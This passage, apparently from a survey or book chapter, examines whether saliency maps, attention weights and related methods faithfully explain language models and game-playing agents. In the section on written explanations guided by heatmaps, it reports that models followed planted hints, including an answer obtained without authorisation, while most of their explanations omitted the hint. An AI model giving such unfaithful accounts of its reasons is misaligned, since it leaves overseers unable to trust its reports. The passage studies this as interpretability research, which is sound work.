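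After the correction, random scores came last on the same film reviews. No method was clearly best on sufficiency across the five datasets and two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Huang and Chan's method, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average on the soft version of comprehensiveness, but the margins were sometimes small. On one of the two models, the best average was 0.520, compared with 0.499 for random scores and 0.490 for plain gradients. For short film reviews, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when $\pi$ was between about 0.5 and 0.65, so they had little success finding a small set of words that was enough for the prediction.

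The correction makes the comparison between methods fairer, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that the model was never trained on sentences with some embeddings set to zero.

### Comparison with random words

Another way to deal with broken text is to break it equally badly for a random choice of words and see whether the heatmap does better. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, keep the top 20% of tokens and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

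$$\text{retention}=\frac{s(\text{kept tokens})-s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{full text})-s(\text{empty})}$$

If the model's score is 0.78 for the full text, 0.72 for the kept tokens and 0.50 for an empty input, retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. Retention is also computed for 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The heatmap's win rate is the share of these random sets that it beats. A useless heatmap should win slightly less than half the time, because ties count as losses.

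They tested seven models, most of them with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, on 500 texts from each of four English tasks. They ran one version of the test that deletes the other 80% of the tokens and another, called infill, that replaces them with stretches of text from other examples. The table shows some of the win rates in percent.

| | Deletion | Infill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs, attention | 86.4 | 42.6 |
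| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs, gradient | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews, attention | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs, attention | 77.3 | 77.5 |

In the first row, the same heatmaps score very well under deletion and worse than random under infill. Neither test is clearly the right one, because deletion leaves fragments and infill can add words that carry their own evidence, such as "slow" from another review. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both and trusting a result when the two agree. That seems sensible, although two imperfect tests can also agree by chance.

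Basu and Chakraborty call a heatmap anti-faithful when its win rate under deletion is below 50%, which happened in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method. The term is a bit strong for most of these, since only two were below 40%. It is fairer to say that the heatmap was no better than picking words at random in about a third of the combinations. Attention did better than gradients in 25 of 28 comparisons under deletion, with an average win rate of 64%, compared with 55% for gradients. This doesn't fit well with the advice from the 2019 debate to replace attention with gradients.

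### Agreement with people

Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether faithful heatmaps look right to people. Human annotators had marked the words in the sentence pairs that justify the correct label. In GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and Mistral, the correlation between a heatmap's overlap with these words and its win rate was below 0.04 in absolute value. On these results, choosing the method with the most sensible-looking heatmaps would not help a developer find a faithful one. However, the test covered only one dataset and three models, and the win rate for a single short text is noisy, which pushes any correlation towards zero.

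Developers sometimes remove whole attention layers from a model to reduce the computation it needs. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and computed new explanations at each step with LIME and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that relies on sampling. On yes-or-no questions, removing eight of the 32 attention layers in Llama-2 7B lowered accuracy only from 77.7% to 76.5%, but the comprehensiveness of the LIME scores fell from 0.282 to 0.112.

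In one study, explanations became less faithful after pruning in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and method, but in only 8 of 16 for Llama-3 8B. Their agreement with human annotations stayed fairly stable. A heatmap for a pruned model can therefore look about as convincing as before, even though it is less useful for predicting what the model does.

Tropeano and colleagues point out that pruning tends to lower a model's confidence, which may explain part of the decline. Comprehensiveness measures a drop in probability, and when a model starts out less confident, the probability has less room to fall. The researchers also had few annotations to compare with (four people each marked eight texts per dataset), and the annotators often disagreed.

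### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can also test heatmaps by deciding in advance which words will matter. In a test that Bastings and colleagues proposed for text classifiers in 2022, researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a made-up token that appears only in texts with a certain label. If the trained model predicts that label for a new text containing the token, even when the rest of the text points to another label, it must be relying on the token, and a faithful heatmap should rank the token first.

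This test has a right answer and doesn't require deleting anything, but the researcher has to train a model specially for it. Because one decisive token is much easier to find than evidence spread over a paragraph, failing the test is more informative than passing it.

Questions about a text offer an easier, approximate check on heatmaps, because the researcher knows where in the text the answer is. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 350 such questions to test their Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score (MACS) on Llama 3.1 8B in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*. For each input token, MACS takes the largest attention weight from any head in each layer, mixes in a small constant so that no single layer can reduce the score to zero, and multiplies the results across layers. A token scores highly only if some head attends strongly to it in nearly every layer.

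The table's first column gives the average precision for locating the answer, which is 1 if a method ranks the answer's tokens above all others. The second column compares how much hiding the highest-scored tokens damages the model's response with how much hiding the lowest-scored tokens damages it.

| | Locating the answer | Hiding tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Attention rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
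| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |

MACS did about as well as AttnLRP and needed no backward pass. In a separate summarisation test, the model generated 7.46 tokens per second when no explanation was computed, 5.69 with MACS and 3.49 with AttnLRP. MACS also used about 18 GB of memory, compared with 24 GB for AttnLRP. So attention weights can produce good heatmaps on a current architecture if one combines them differently from rollout.

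The precision figures somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy. A method like MACS produces a new heatmap for every token the model writes, and Lan and colleagues counted only the one that located the answer best. A user who doesn't already know the answer can't pick out that heatmap. AtMan produces a single heatmap for the whole response, so it didn't benefit from this selection. Lan and colleagues also scored only tokens from the text itself, which leaves out the start-of-text token, where an attention sink would probably have produced a very high MACS score.

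### Learning which heads to trust

MACS treats all heads alike before taking the maximum. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) make a stronger case for attention by learning how much to rely on each head, since averaging over heads mixes the useful ones with the rest. They asked Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini about the field goals in a report on an American football game. One head in layer 19 attended to the three distances in the model's answer, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to parts of the report that seemed unrelated.

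Their method, AT2, scores a source, which can be a token, a sentence or a passage, by

$$\tau(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the source while the model writes its answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ says how far to trust that head. To learn the $\theta$ values, Cohen-Wang and colleagues block the model's attention to a random half of the sources and record how likely the original answer still is. They do this 32 times for each of 2,000 training texts. They then choose the values for which the summed scores of the remaining sources best predict these results.

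On Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 predicted the effect of removing sources about as well as a method that runs many removals on every new text. It consistently beat gradient length and the plain average over heads, which did quite badly on Phi-3.5-mini. The values it learned from a general set of instructions also worked well on news summaries and questions. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2's scores to discard the less important passages before a model answered a question, the answers improved.

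The training takes about 64,000 runs of the model and must be repeated for each new model. Scoring an answer then takes less than half as long as a single run. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to images, using the attention of all the heads (1,152 in a model with 32 layers of 36 heads each) to predict the effect of removing a region.

AT2 is good evidence that attention weights contain information about which sources an answer depends on, which was in doubt after 2019. But the raw weights weren't enough to show this, and AT2 also needed results from experiments that removed sources. An AT2 heatmap is best understood as a prediction of a removal experiment that takes little compute, so it shares the weaknesses of those experiments. AT2 has an advantage in predicting them because one way to remove a source is to block attention to it,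 and attention weights are well suited to predicting the effect of that.

Adding up scores can't represent sources that interact. For example, if each of two passages contains the answer, removing one may change nothing while removing both ruins the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that AT2 also can't answer contrastive questions, such as why the model wrote "cat" instead of "dog". If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both.

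### Long answers and reasoning traces

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 of these reasoning traces from a 14-billion-parameter model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten difficult maths problems. The average trace had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. For a trace of that length, a heatmap that scored each token against every earlier token would contain almost nine million scores.

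A heatmap of only the final answer is small enough to read, but it doesn't explain the reasoning that led to the answer. For example, it may accurately show that the model copied the answer from the last line of its calculation without showing why the model did that calculation.

Bogdan and colleagues therefore score whole sentences by running the model again. They go back to the start of a sentence $S$ and let the model continue 100 times, which usually produces a different sentence there. They keep the continuations in which the new sentence means something different from $S$, and compare their final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep $S$:

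$$\text{importance}(S)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\text{answer}\mid S\text{ replaced})\,\|\,p(\text{answer}\mid S\text{ kept})\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 0 if the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as they differ.

The sentences with the highest scores usually set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step. In a simpler test, Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, and calculations had the largest effect instead. The two results are compatible. Suppose the model writes that it will check its work by converting a number to decimal. The answer changes only once the model has done the arithmetic, but the earlier sentence led to that change, because almost every continuation after it would include much the same arithmetic.

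The same study also tested two methods that use the model's internals and take less compute than resampling. Some attention heads in the later layers concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and these are again mostly sentences about planning, doubt or checking. But the attention a sentence receives from these heads had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences in the resampling test. The second method blocks all attention to a sentence and measures the change in later ones. Its results had a correlation of 0.20 with those from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

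Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial because resampling is noisy and also counts indirect effects that blocking attention leaves out. Even so, a correlation of 0.2 is too weak for an attention map to replace resampling, although resampling an average trace takes more than 14,000 continuations. The study used problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so single sentences may matter less when the model is nearly certain to get the answer right.

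### Closed models

Attention weights, gradients and AttnLRP require access to the model's internals. Companies usually let outsiders use their strongest models only through an interface that returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens. Nearly all the measurements above come from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and we don't know whether heatmaps of the largest closed models would be more or less faithful.

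Users of a closed model can still change the input and run it again, which is all that LIME and Kernel SHAP require. They can also resample a reasoning trace if the company shows the reasoning and lets them restart it from the middle.

Deleting each word of a 1,000-word prompt in turn takes 1,000 runs if the interface returns probabilities. If it returns only text, the user has to estimate each probability from repeated answers. With 100 answers per deletion, this takes 100,000 runs, and an estimate near 50% still has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is too large to detect small effects. Removing sentences or passages instead of words takes fewer runs but makes the heatmap coarser.

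Testing a specific suspicion, such as whether the word "final" made the buying agent refuse, takes much less computation. With 100 runs that include the word and 100 that omit it, the difference in refusal rates would have a standard error of at most about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large effect.

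## Why these methods return token scores for a single input

The test on "final" can only show whether one word mattered in one message. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap is similarly limited, because it gives one score per token for a single prediction.

### Parts of one input, and one output

Only something that is part of the input can get a score, so the seller's likely next move can't get one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same point about photographs, where people want to know whether a concept such as "human" or "glass" mattered and pixel scores don't show this. Scoring larger units has the same limit. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* describes a method that scores parts of a long context, but those are still parts of the input.

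Two properties can also share the same pixels or words. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) gives the example of a picture's background texture and its colour cast. Both cover the same pixels, so a heatmap that marks those pixels doesn't show which property the model used. Similarly, a seller's tone and the content of the offer share the same words.

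The scores also describe only one input. A linear model gives each feature the same coefficient for every input, but a neural network can rely on different features for different inputs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) shows that a network recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. Averaging the heatmaps doesn't produce a general rule. The average for ships highlighted the centre of the image, presumably because most photographs have the ship there. Delzer and Bender point out that a few reassuring heatmaps also can't show that a model never relies on a watermark, because those images may not contain one.

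Finally, the scores usually explain the logit or probability of one output rather than its difference from a specific alternative. A map for "refuse" therefore mixes evidence against accepting with evidence against making a counteroffer and against everything else the agent could have written.

### Two functions with the same scores

One number per word can't show how words combine. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if two words are present and 0 if they are absent, and compare a model that multiplies them with a model that averages them:

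$$f(x)=x_1x_2,\qquad g(x)=\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}$$

The first model needs both words, as a classifier might need both "not" and "bad" to recognise mild praise. In the second, each word adds something by itself, like "funny" and "moving". Both models output 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients average the gradient along the line between these points, where both inputs equal $\alpha$:

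$$\mathrm{IG}_1(f)=\int_0^1\alpha\,d\alpha=\frac12,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_1(g)=\int_0^1\frac12\,d\alpha=\frac12$$

The second word gets the same scores by symmetry, so the two heatmaps are identical even though the models behave differently when a word is missing.

| | Product | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients for the two words | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Output with both words | 1 | 1 |
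| Output without the first word | 0 | 1/2 |
| Output without either word | 0 | 0 |

Deleting a word with a score of 1/2 halves the output of the average but reduces the output of the product to 0, so a reader can't infer the effect of deletion from the score alone. Shapley values have the same problem. In the product, a word contributes 0 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the mean, 1/2.

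Plain gradients distinguish these two models, because at (1, 1) the product has gradients of 1 and 1, while the average has gradients of 1/2 and 1/2. But they can't distinguish the product from $x_1+x_2-1$, which has the same gradients and the same output at (1, 1). Deleting either word also lowers both functions to 0. Deleting both words gives 0 for the product and −1 for $x_1+x_2-1$.

A text of 20 words has more than a million combinations of present and absent words, each with its own output. No formula can produce 20 scores that determine all these outputs unless each word contributes independently of the others.

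### What people can do with heatmaps

These limits would matter less if people could work out the missing information themselves. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. They collected 2,166 predictions about two models from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews, and the other used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

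In one version of the test, participants studied 16 examples of the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and tried the new inputs again. In the other version, they saw an input with the model's prediction and predicted the model's output on an altered copy, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Hase and Bansal balanced the data so that participants couldn't succeed by guessing the correct label.

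On the tabular data, LIME scores raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points from an average of about 71% (p = 0.014). On text, they raised it by 0.99 points from about 63% (p = 0.834), but the margin of error was almost 10 points, so the result doesn't rule out a useful effect. The difference may be because a table has the same columns for every person, so a score for education in one record is informative about the next, while the words that matter in one review may not appear in another.

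The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. When "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" were replaced with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid", the prediction became negative. LIME had given all three original words small weights, below 0.04, and a score for "human" contains no information about the effect of "devoid". After participants had seen explanations, only 7 of 13 answers were right, and none of the five methods in the study improved on the earlier answers.

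Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions of the model's output, so asking users whether a heatmap helped them is a poor substitute for testing how well they can predict that output.

Akula and Zhu (2022) measured trust and reliance in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*. The title is misleading, because their "attention based" explanations were heatmaps from five other methods, including LIME, LRP and SmoothGrad, for a network that identifies birds in photographs. They assigned 180 people at random to nine groups. Five groups saw heatmaps, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw only the network's predictions. Participants then judged which images the network would classify correctly. The study counted trust as justified when a participant correctly expected the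 network to succeed or fail, and its measure of reliance combined both cases.

The heatmap groups did not differ significantly from the group without explanations. The groups that saw scores for concepts, or changes to the image that would alter the prediction, did significantly better. They also rated their explanations far more useful, at 7.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 1.5 to 2.1 for heatmaps. With about 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small benefit from heatmaps, and Akula and Zhu don't print the trust figures. The results also don't apply directly to text or attention weights.

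In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people read saliency colours correctly. They showed 150 short review sentences to each of 50 crowdworkers and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to a model. The colours were random, so a word's length or meaning should not have affected the ratings. Colour had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings, but participants also rated words as more important if they were longer (up to about eight letters), if they expressed strong sentiment or if the sentence was short. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they didn't see why a full stop would matter.

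A German study with 25 people and a different task also found effects of word length and sentence length. A third study, which used real integrated gradients, found an effect of word length but not of sentence length. Bar charts removed the effect of word length, so part of the problem is that longer words have a larger coloured area. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reports that neighbouring words also have an influence.

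People also use the scores to infer whether a model combined words. One participant saw a dark "it" in "took care of it" and said that "it" means nothing outside the phrase. But the spaces between the words were uncoloured, so the participant concluded that the model had judged "it" by itself, and gave the word a 7. There was no model in this case, and the format colours words separately whether or not a model combines them.

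### Naming the alternative output

The contrastive explanations from Yin and Neubig remove the ambiguity about what an output is being compared with. For gradient times input, the contrastive score is

$$s_t^*=e_t\cdot\nabla_{e_t}\big(z_{\text{target}}-z_{\text{alternative}}\big)$$

where $z$ is a logit. This equals the token's ordinary score for the target minus its score for the alternative. If "from" scores 2.0 for "barking" and 1.9 for "crying", the contrastive score is 0.1. If "dog" scores 0.9 and −0.3, it is 1.2. The subtraction removes what the two outputs have in common.

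Yin and Neubig compared ordinary and contrastive maps on sentences where grammar determines which word should matter. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Contrastive maps usually identified these words better than random scores did, but ordinary maps didn't always. The advantage of contrastive maps over ordinary ones tended to be larger when the relevant word was further from the prediction.

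The explanations helped people only slightly. Ten graduate students in machine learning made 4,000 guesses about which of two words GPT-2 gave a higher probability. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The last difference was statistically significant. However, the students saw a saliency map for the same prediction they had to guess. Hase and Bansal avoided this because an explanation can give away the answer. Yin and Neubig think saliency maps are unlikely to do so.

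A contrastive map still scores each token of one input separately. The user also has to choose an alternative output for comparison, which is harder when an agent writes whole messages. If a refusal and a counteroffer both begin with "I", contrasting their first tokens is useless.

### Scores for pairs of words

An interaction score measures how much the joint effect of two words differs from the sum of their separate effects:

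$$I_{12}=f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0)$$

The interaction score is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the product and 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 0 = 0 for the average, so it distinguishes the two models that integrated gradients could not. A negative score indicates redundancy. For example, if either of two passages is enough to answer a question, the score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

Scoring groups of tokens is difficult because there are so many groups. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, which are far too many to display and take a lot of computation to score. Scores for pairs can also miss interactions among larger groups. For example, if the output is $x_1x_2x_3$, where $x_i$ is 1 when word $i$ is present and 0 when it is absent, the interaction between the first two words is 0 without the third word and 1 with it. Scores for groups also still refer only to words in one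 text.

### Clustering many heatmaps

Lapuschkin and colleagues used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to try to infer a model's general behaviour from single cases. They compute an LRP heatmap for every image in a class, measure how similar each pair is, and group the similar ones. A person then works out what the heatmaps in each group have in common.

They applied it to an older type of image classifier that recognised horses with high accuracy. SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps, which focused on:

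- a horse and its rider
- a source tag in the corner of upright pictures
- a source tag in the corner of wide pictures
- hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding.

About a fifth of the horse pictures contained the tag. Cutting it out weakened the prediction considerably, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". These interventions establish that the classifier used the tag.

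SpRAy also revealed that a neural network partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding at the edges of the image, which was usually plain blue because of the sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

This largely removes the restriction to a single input, at least for inputs like those in the dataset. But the units are still pixels, which explains why one shortcut, the source tag, appears as two groups. Delzer and Bender describe a common way to measure the similarity of two heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$:

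$$s_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The formula compares the heatmaps pixel by pixel, so two tags in different places score as no more alike than a tag and a horse. The problem is worse for text, because the fifth word of one message has no particular connection with the fifth word of another. Delzer and Bender recommend clustering scores from deeper layers, which can separate properties that overlap in the image. In their experiments, SpRAy still performed poorly on complex features and on groups that were very rare in the data. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) automates the search for suspicious clusters, but a person still has to interpret them.

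### Scores for concepts

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), replaces pixels with concepts that the user chooses. To find out whether stripes matter to a classifier's recognition of zebras, a researcher collects some pictures with stripes and some without. The researcher runs them through the network, records the activations $a$ in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, $v$, represents stripes. The sensitivity of the "zebra" output to stripes is then

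$$S=\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v$$

If the gradient is (0.5, 2.0) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.9. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version of TCAV that averages this sensitivity over all inputs the model assigns to a class and compares the result with that for random images. The score therefore applies to a class rather than a single picture, and the concept doesn't have to occupy particular pixels or words.

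TCAV can only test concepts for which someone has collected examples. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* leaves finding concepts automatically to future work. The direction $v$ may also represent something other than the intended concept. If most of the striped pictures show zebras and most of the others don't, $v$ will partly represent zebras. For this reason, Delzer and Bender take both sets of examples from the same class. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* is about adversarial attacks on tools like TCAV, so TCAV is no safer than gradients when someone has a reason to mislead.

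Concept scores also have the problem of combinations. If the two words in the earlier example are replaced with two concepts, such as stripes and the shape of a horse, both get positive scores whether the network needs them together or simply adds their separate effects. A plain concept score also doesn't specify an alternative output, although concept scores can be contrastive. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) project a text's internal representation to keep only the features that separate two possible labels, then attribute the decision to either concepts or words.

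### Written explanations guided by a heatmap

Unlike a heatmap, a sentence can express concepts, combinations and alternatives. *Faithfulness Serum* (Alon, Zimerman and Wolf, 2026) therefore uses heatmaps to improve the explanations that language models write about their own answers.

Alon and colleagues first needed cases where they knew part of the real reason for a model's answer. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is C". If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. They collected 1,000 such cases for each of four kinds of hint and asked the model for its reasons. A second language model judged whether each explanation relied on the hint, and people agreed with its judgements about 93% of the time.

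To guide the explanation, they compute a relevance score $R_i$ for each token of the question with a refined version of AttnLRP. While the model writes its explanation, they add a multiple of this score to the attention weight $A_i$ on the same token in three layers:

$$A_i'=A_i+\alpha R_i$$

They set $\alpha$ as high as possible without making the text repetitive. The table gives the percentage of Llama 3.1 8B's explanations that acknowledged the hint. They used the general prompt to ask only for the reasons behind the choice, and the specific prompt to also ask the model to name any hint from outside the question.

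| Kind of hint | General prompt | General prompt with guidance | Specific prompt | Specific prompt with guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer obtained without authorisation | 8.6 | 15.9 | 48.3 | 62.3 |
| Answer in the metadata | 3.0 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Someone's opinion | 36.1 | 47.7 | 59.4 | 65.6 |
| Answer hidden in code | 2.8 | 10.7 | 24.5 | 25.8 |

Guidance helped with every kind of hint, but less when Alon and colleagues replaced the relevance scores with attention rollout. With the general prompt, however, most explanations still left out the hint. For three of the four kinds of hint, asking directly about hints improved the explanations more than the heatmap did.

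I also think the test somewhat favours the method. Directing the model's attention to the hint makes it more likely to mention the hint, which is most of what the test requires. The heatmap provides only token scores, so anything the explanation says about how the evidence fits together still comes from the model's ordinary writing and is no better supported than it would be without the heatmap.

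Other researchers test the content of a written explanation directly. Chen, Ko and colleagues have a model list and weight the factors behind its answer, and probe its behaviour in terms of those factors because deleting single words often doesn't correspond to a meaningful change in any of them. Chuang, Wang and colleagues, in *FaithLM*, propose that contradicting a faithful explanation should shift the model's prediction. If the buying agent wrote that it refused because the seller would lower the price, a researcher could tell it that the seller can't go below 90 and see whether it accepts. If it does, its decision is sensitive to this information, but it might not have considered the seller's next move until the researcher mentioned it.

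## Saliency maps of agents that act over many steps

A heatmap of the buying agent's refusal covers one step in a negotiation that may run to dozens of messages. To find out whether the refusal was part of a plan to get a lower price, a researcher also has to look at what the agent does next and what it would do if the seller answered differently. Most research on saliency maps for agents uses video games or board games, where researchers can change a situation and replay it as often as they like.

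These agents usually learn by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards such as points, and adjusts its policy to collect more of them. Many agents also learn to estimate how much reward is still to come. The value of a situation $s$ is

$$V(s)=\mathbb E\big[r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2r_{t+2}+\dots\big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of an immediate one. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the same sum if the agent takes action $a$ first. A saliency map can explain either the policy or the value. A value map does involve the future, but only as a single total, so it can't separate the later events that make up the total.

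*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts methods by whether they explain a single action, a particular sequence of interactions or the whole policy. A saliency map of one frame explains a single action, but people often use such maps to draw conclusions about sequences or the whole policy.

### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied agents that play old Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Their network outputs both a policy and a value, and has a memory of earlier frames. To score a region, they blur it in the latest frame, run the network again and measure the change in each output:

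$$S_\pi=\tfrac12\lVert u(I_{1:t})-u(I'_{1:t})\rVert^2,\qquad S_V=\tfrac12\big(V(I_{1:t})-V(I'_{1:t})\big)^2$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is all the frames so far, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same frames with the blur, and $u$ is the action logits. Blurring a ball makes its position less certain but, unlike a grey square, doesn't add a new object to the picture.

If the blur changes three logits from (2, 0.5, 0) to (1, 1.5, 0), the policy score is 1. If it changes them to (3, 1.5, 1), the score is 1.5, even though every action is as likely as before. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because the maps looked sharper, but a region highlighted on such a map doesn't always affect what the agent does.

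Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. As the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. They took this as evidence that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works only against this predictable opponent. They may be right, but they made the map by blurring only the latest frame, so an agent that tracked the ball from memory could produce much the same map. Playing the agent against a different opponent would be a more direct test.

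They had stronger evidence from a test with a known answer. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained agents to predict that move. Control agents got random hint pixels. The two kinds of agent looked the same in play, but the maps clearly distinguished them in all three games. Of 31 students who watched videos of both agents playing Breakout, 35.5% said the control agent had the more robust strategy. That rose to 58.1% after they saw the same videos with saliency maps. A saliency map can therefore reveal a shortcut that the agent's behaviour does not show, at least if the shortcut uses a separate part of the screen.

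The maps also helped with debugging. They showed that agents that played Ms. Pac-Man badly weren't tracking the ghosts, so Greydanus and colleagues checked the rewards and found that the agent received no penalty for being caught.

### Attention built into the agent

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built attention into the agent itself instead of explaining a finished agent. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, the agent's policy receives the screen only through attention. A vision network turns the screen into a grid of 27 × 20 positions, each with a key and a value. Each of four attention heads then takes a weighted average of the values, as in a transformer. The queries come from the agent's memory from the previous step, so what it attends to can depend on what has happened so far. In multi-agent learning, a similar mechanism can assign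 weights to other agents instead of places on a screen.

The agent performed about as well as strong agents without this bottleneck. In Space Invaders, two heads attended to points on either side of the player's ship, and the agent moved away when a bullet crossed one of them. In Ms. Pac-Man, a head swept along the paths ahead of the player, and the agent took another path if there was a ghost. Mott and colleagues call this forward planning, but the agent might only be checking nearby corridors for danger, which would produce the same sweep without comparing plans.

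To test whether attention guided the agent's actions, the researchers pasted an extra fish into Seaquest at a time and place where fish never appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The fish wasn't part of the game, so it survived, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is good evidence that the agent responds to fish rather than replaying a memorised sequence. In another test, the researchers set every weight below a tenth of the head's maximum to zero, and the agent's performance in four games did not drop. Positions with low weights therefore matter little to this agent, which isn't true of every attention map.

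The positions with high weights are harder to interpret, because the vision network also has a memory and combines information from neighbouring positions before passing it to the heads. As in a transformer's later layers, the weight on a position applies to whatever information has collected there. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the maps may not fully explain a decision.

### Testing what people infer from the maps

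Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to make a total of 46 claims about an agent's behaviour. All 46 treated the salient areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also offered an explanation of what the agent was doing. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. For one of these, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes, so they placed an extra pellet next to a route from training. The agent left the pellet and carried on as before.

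Some claims were impossible to test. One paper said that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this.

Atrey and colleagues also object to how saliency methods change the input. A blur changes the pixels but not the game's state, which includes the positions of the ball, paddle and bricks, yet people use the maps to make claims about objects such as balls and tunnels. Blurring also produces a picture that the game would never draw, so the network's response to it may mean little. Atrey and colleagues therefore used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers move objects and then draws the new screen correctly. They computed three kinds of map for each altered state, using gradients, blurring and masking whole objects.

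A Breakout player can score quickly by digging a tunnel through the wall of bricks and bouncing the ball around behind it. Greydanus and colleagues had seen the value map highlight one side of the wall as their agent began to tunnel. Atrey and colleagues also found high saliency on a tunnel, and they tested whether the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If it had, the saliency should follow the tunnel when it moves. They mirrored the bricks, first alone and then together with the ball and paddle, and the saliency pattern did not follow the tunnel in either case. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency on the tunnel weakened as it moved left and strengthened as it moved right, so the saliency depended on the location at least as much as on the tunnel.

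This rules out a simple reading of the original map. But Atrey and colleagues measured only saliency after the change, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent that aims at tunnels only where it usually digs them would also fail the test, even though the original explanation would be partly right.

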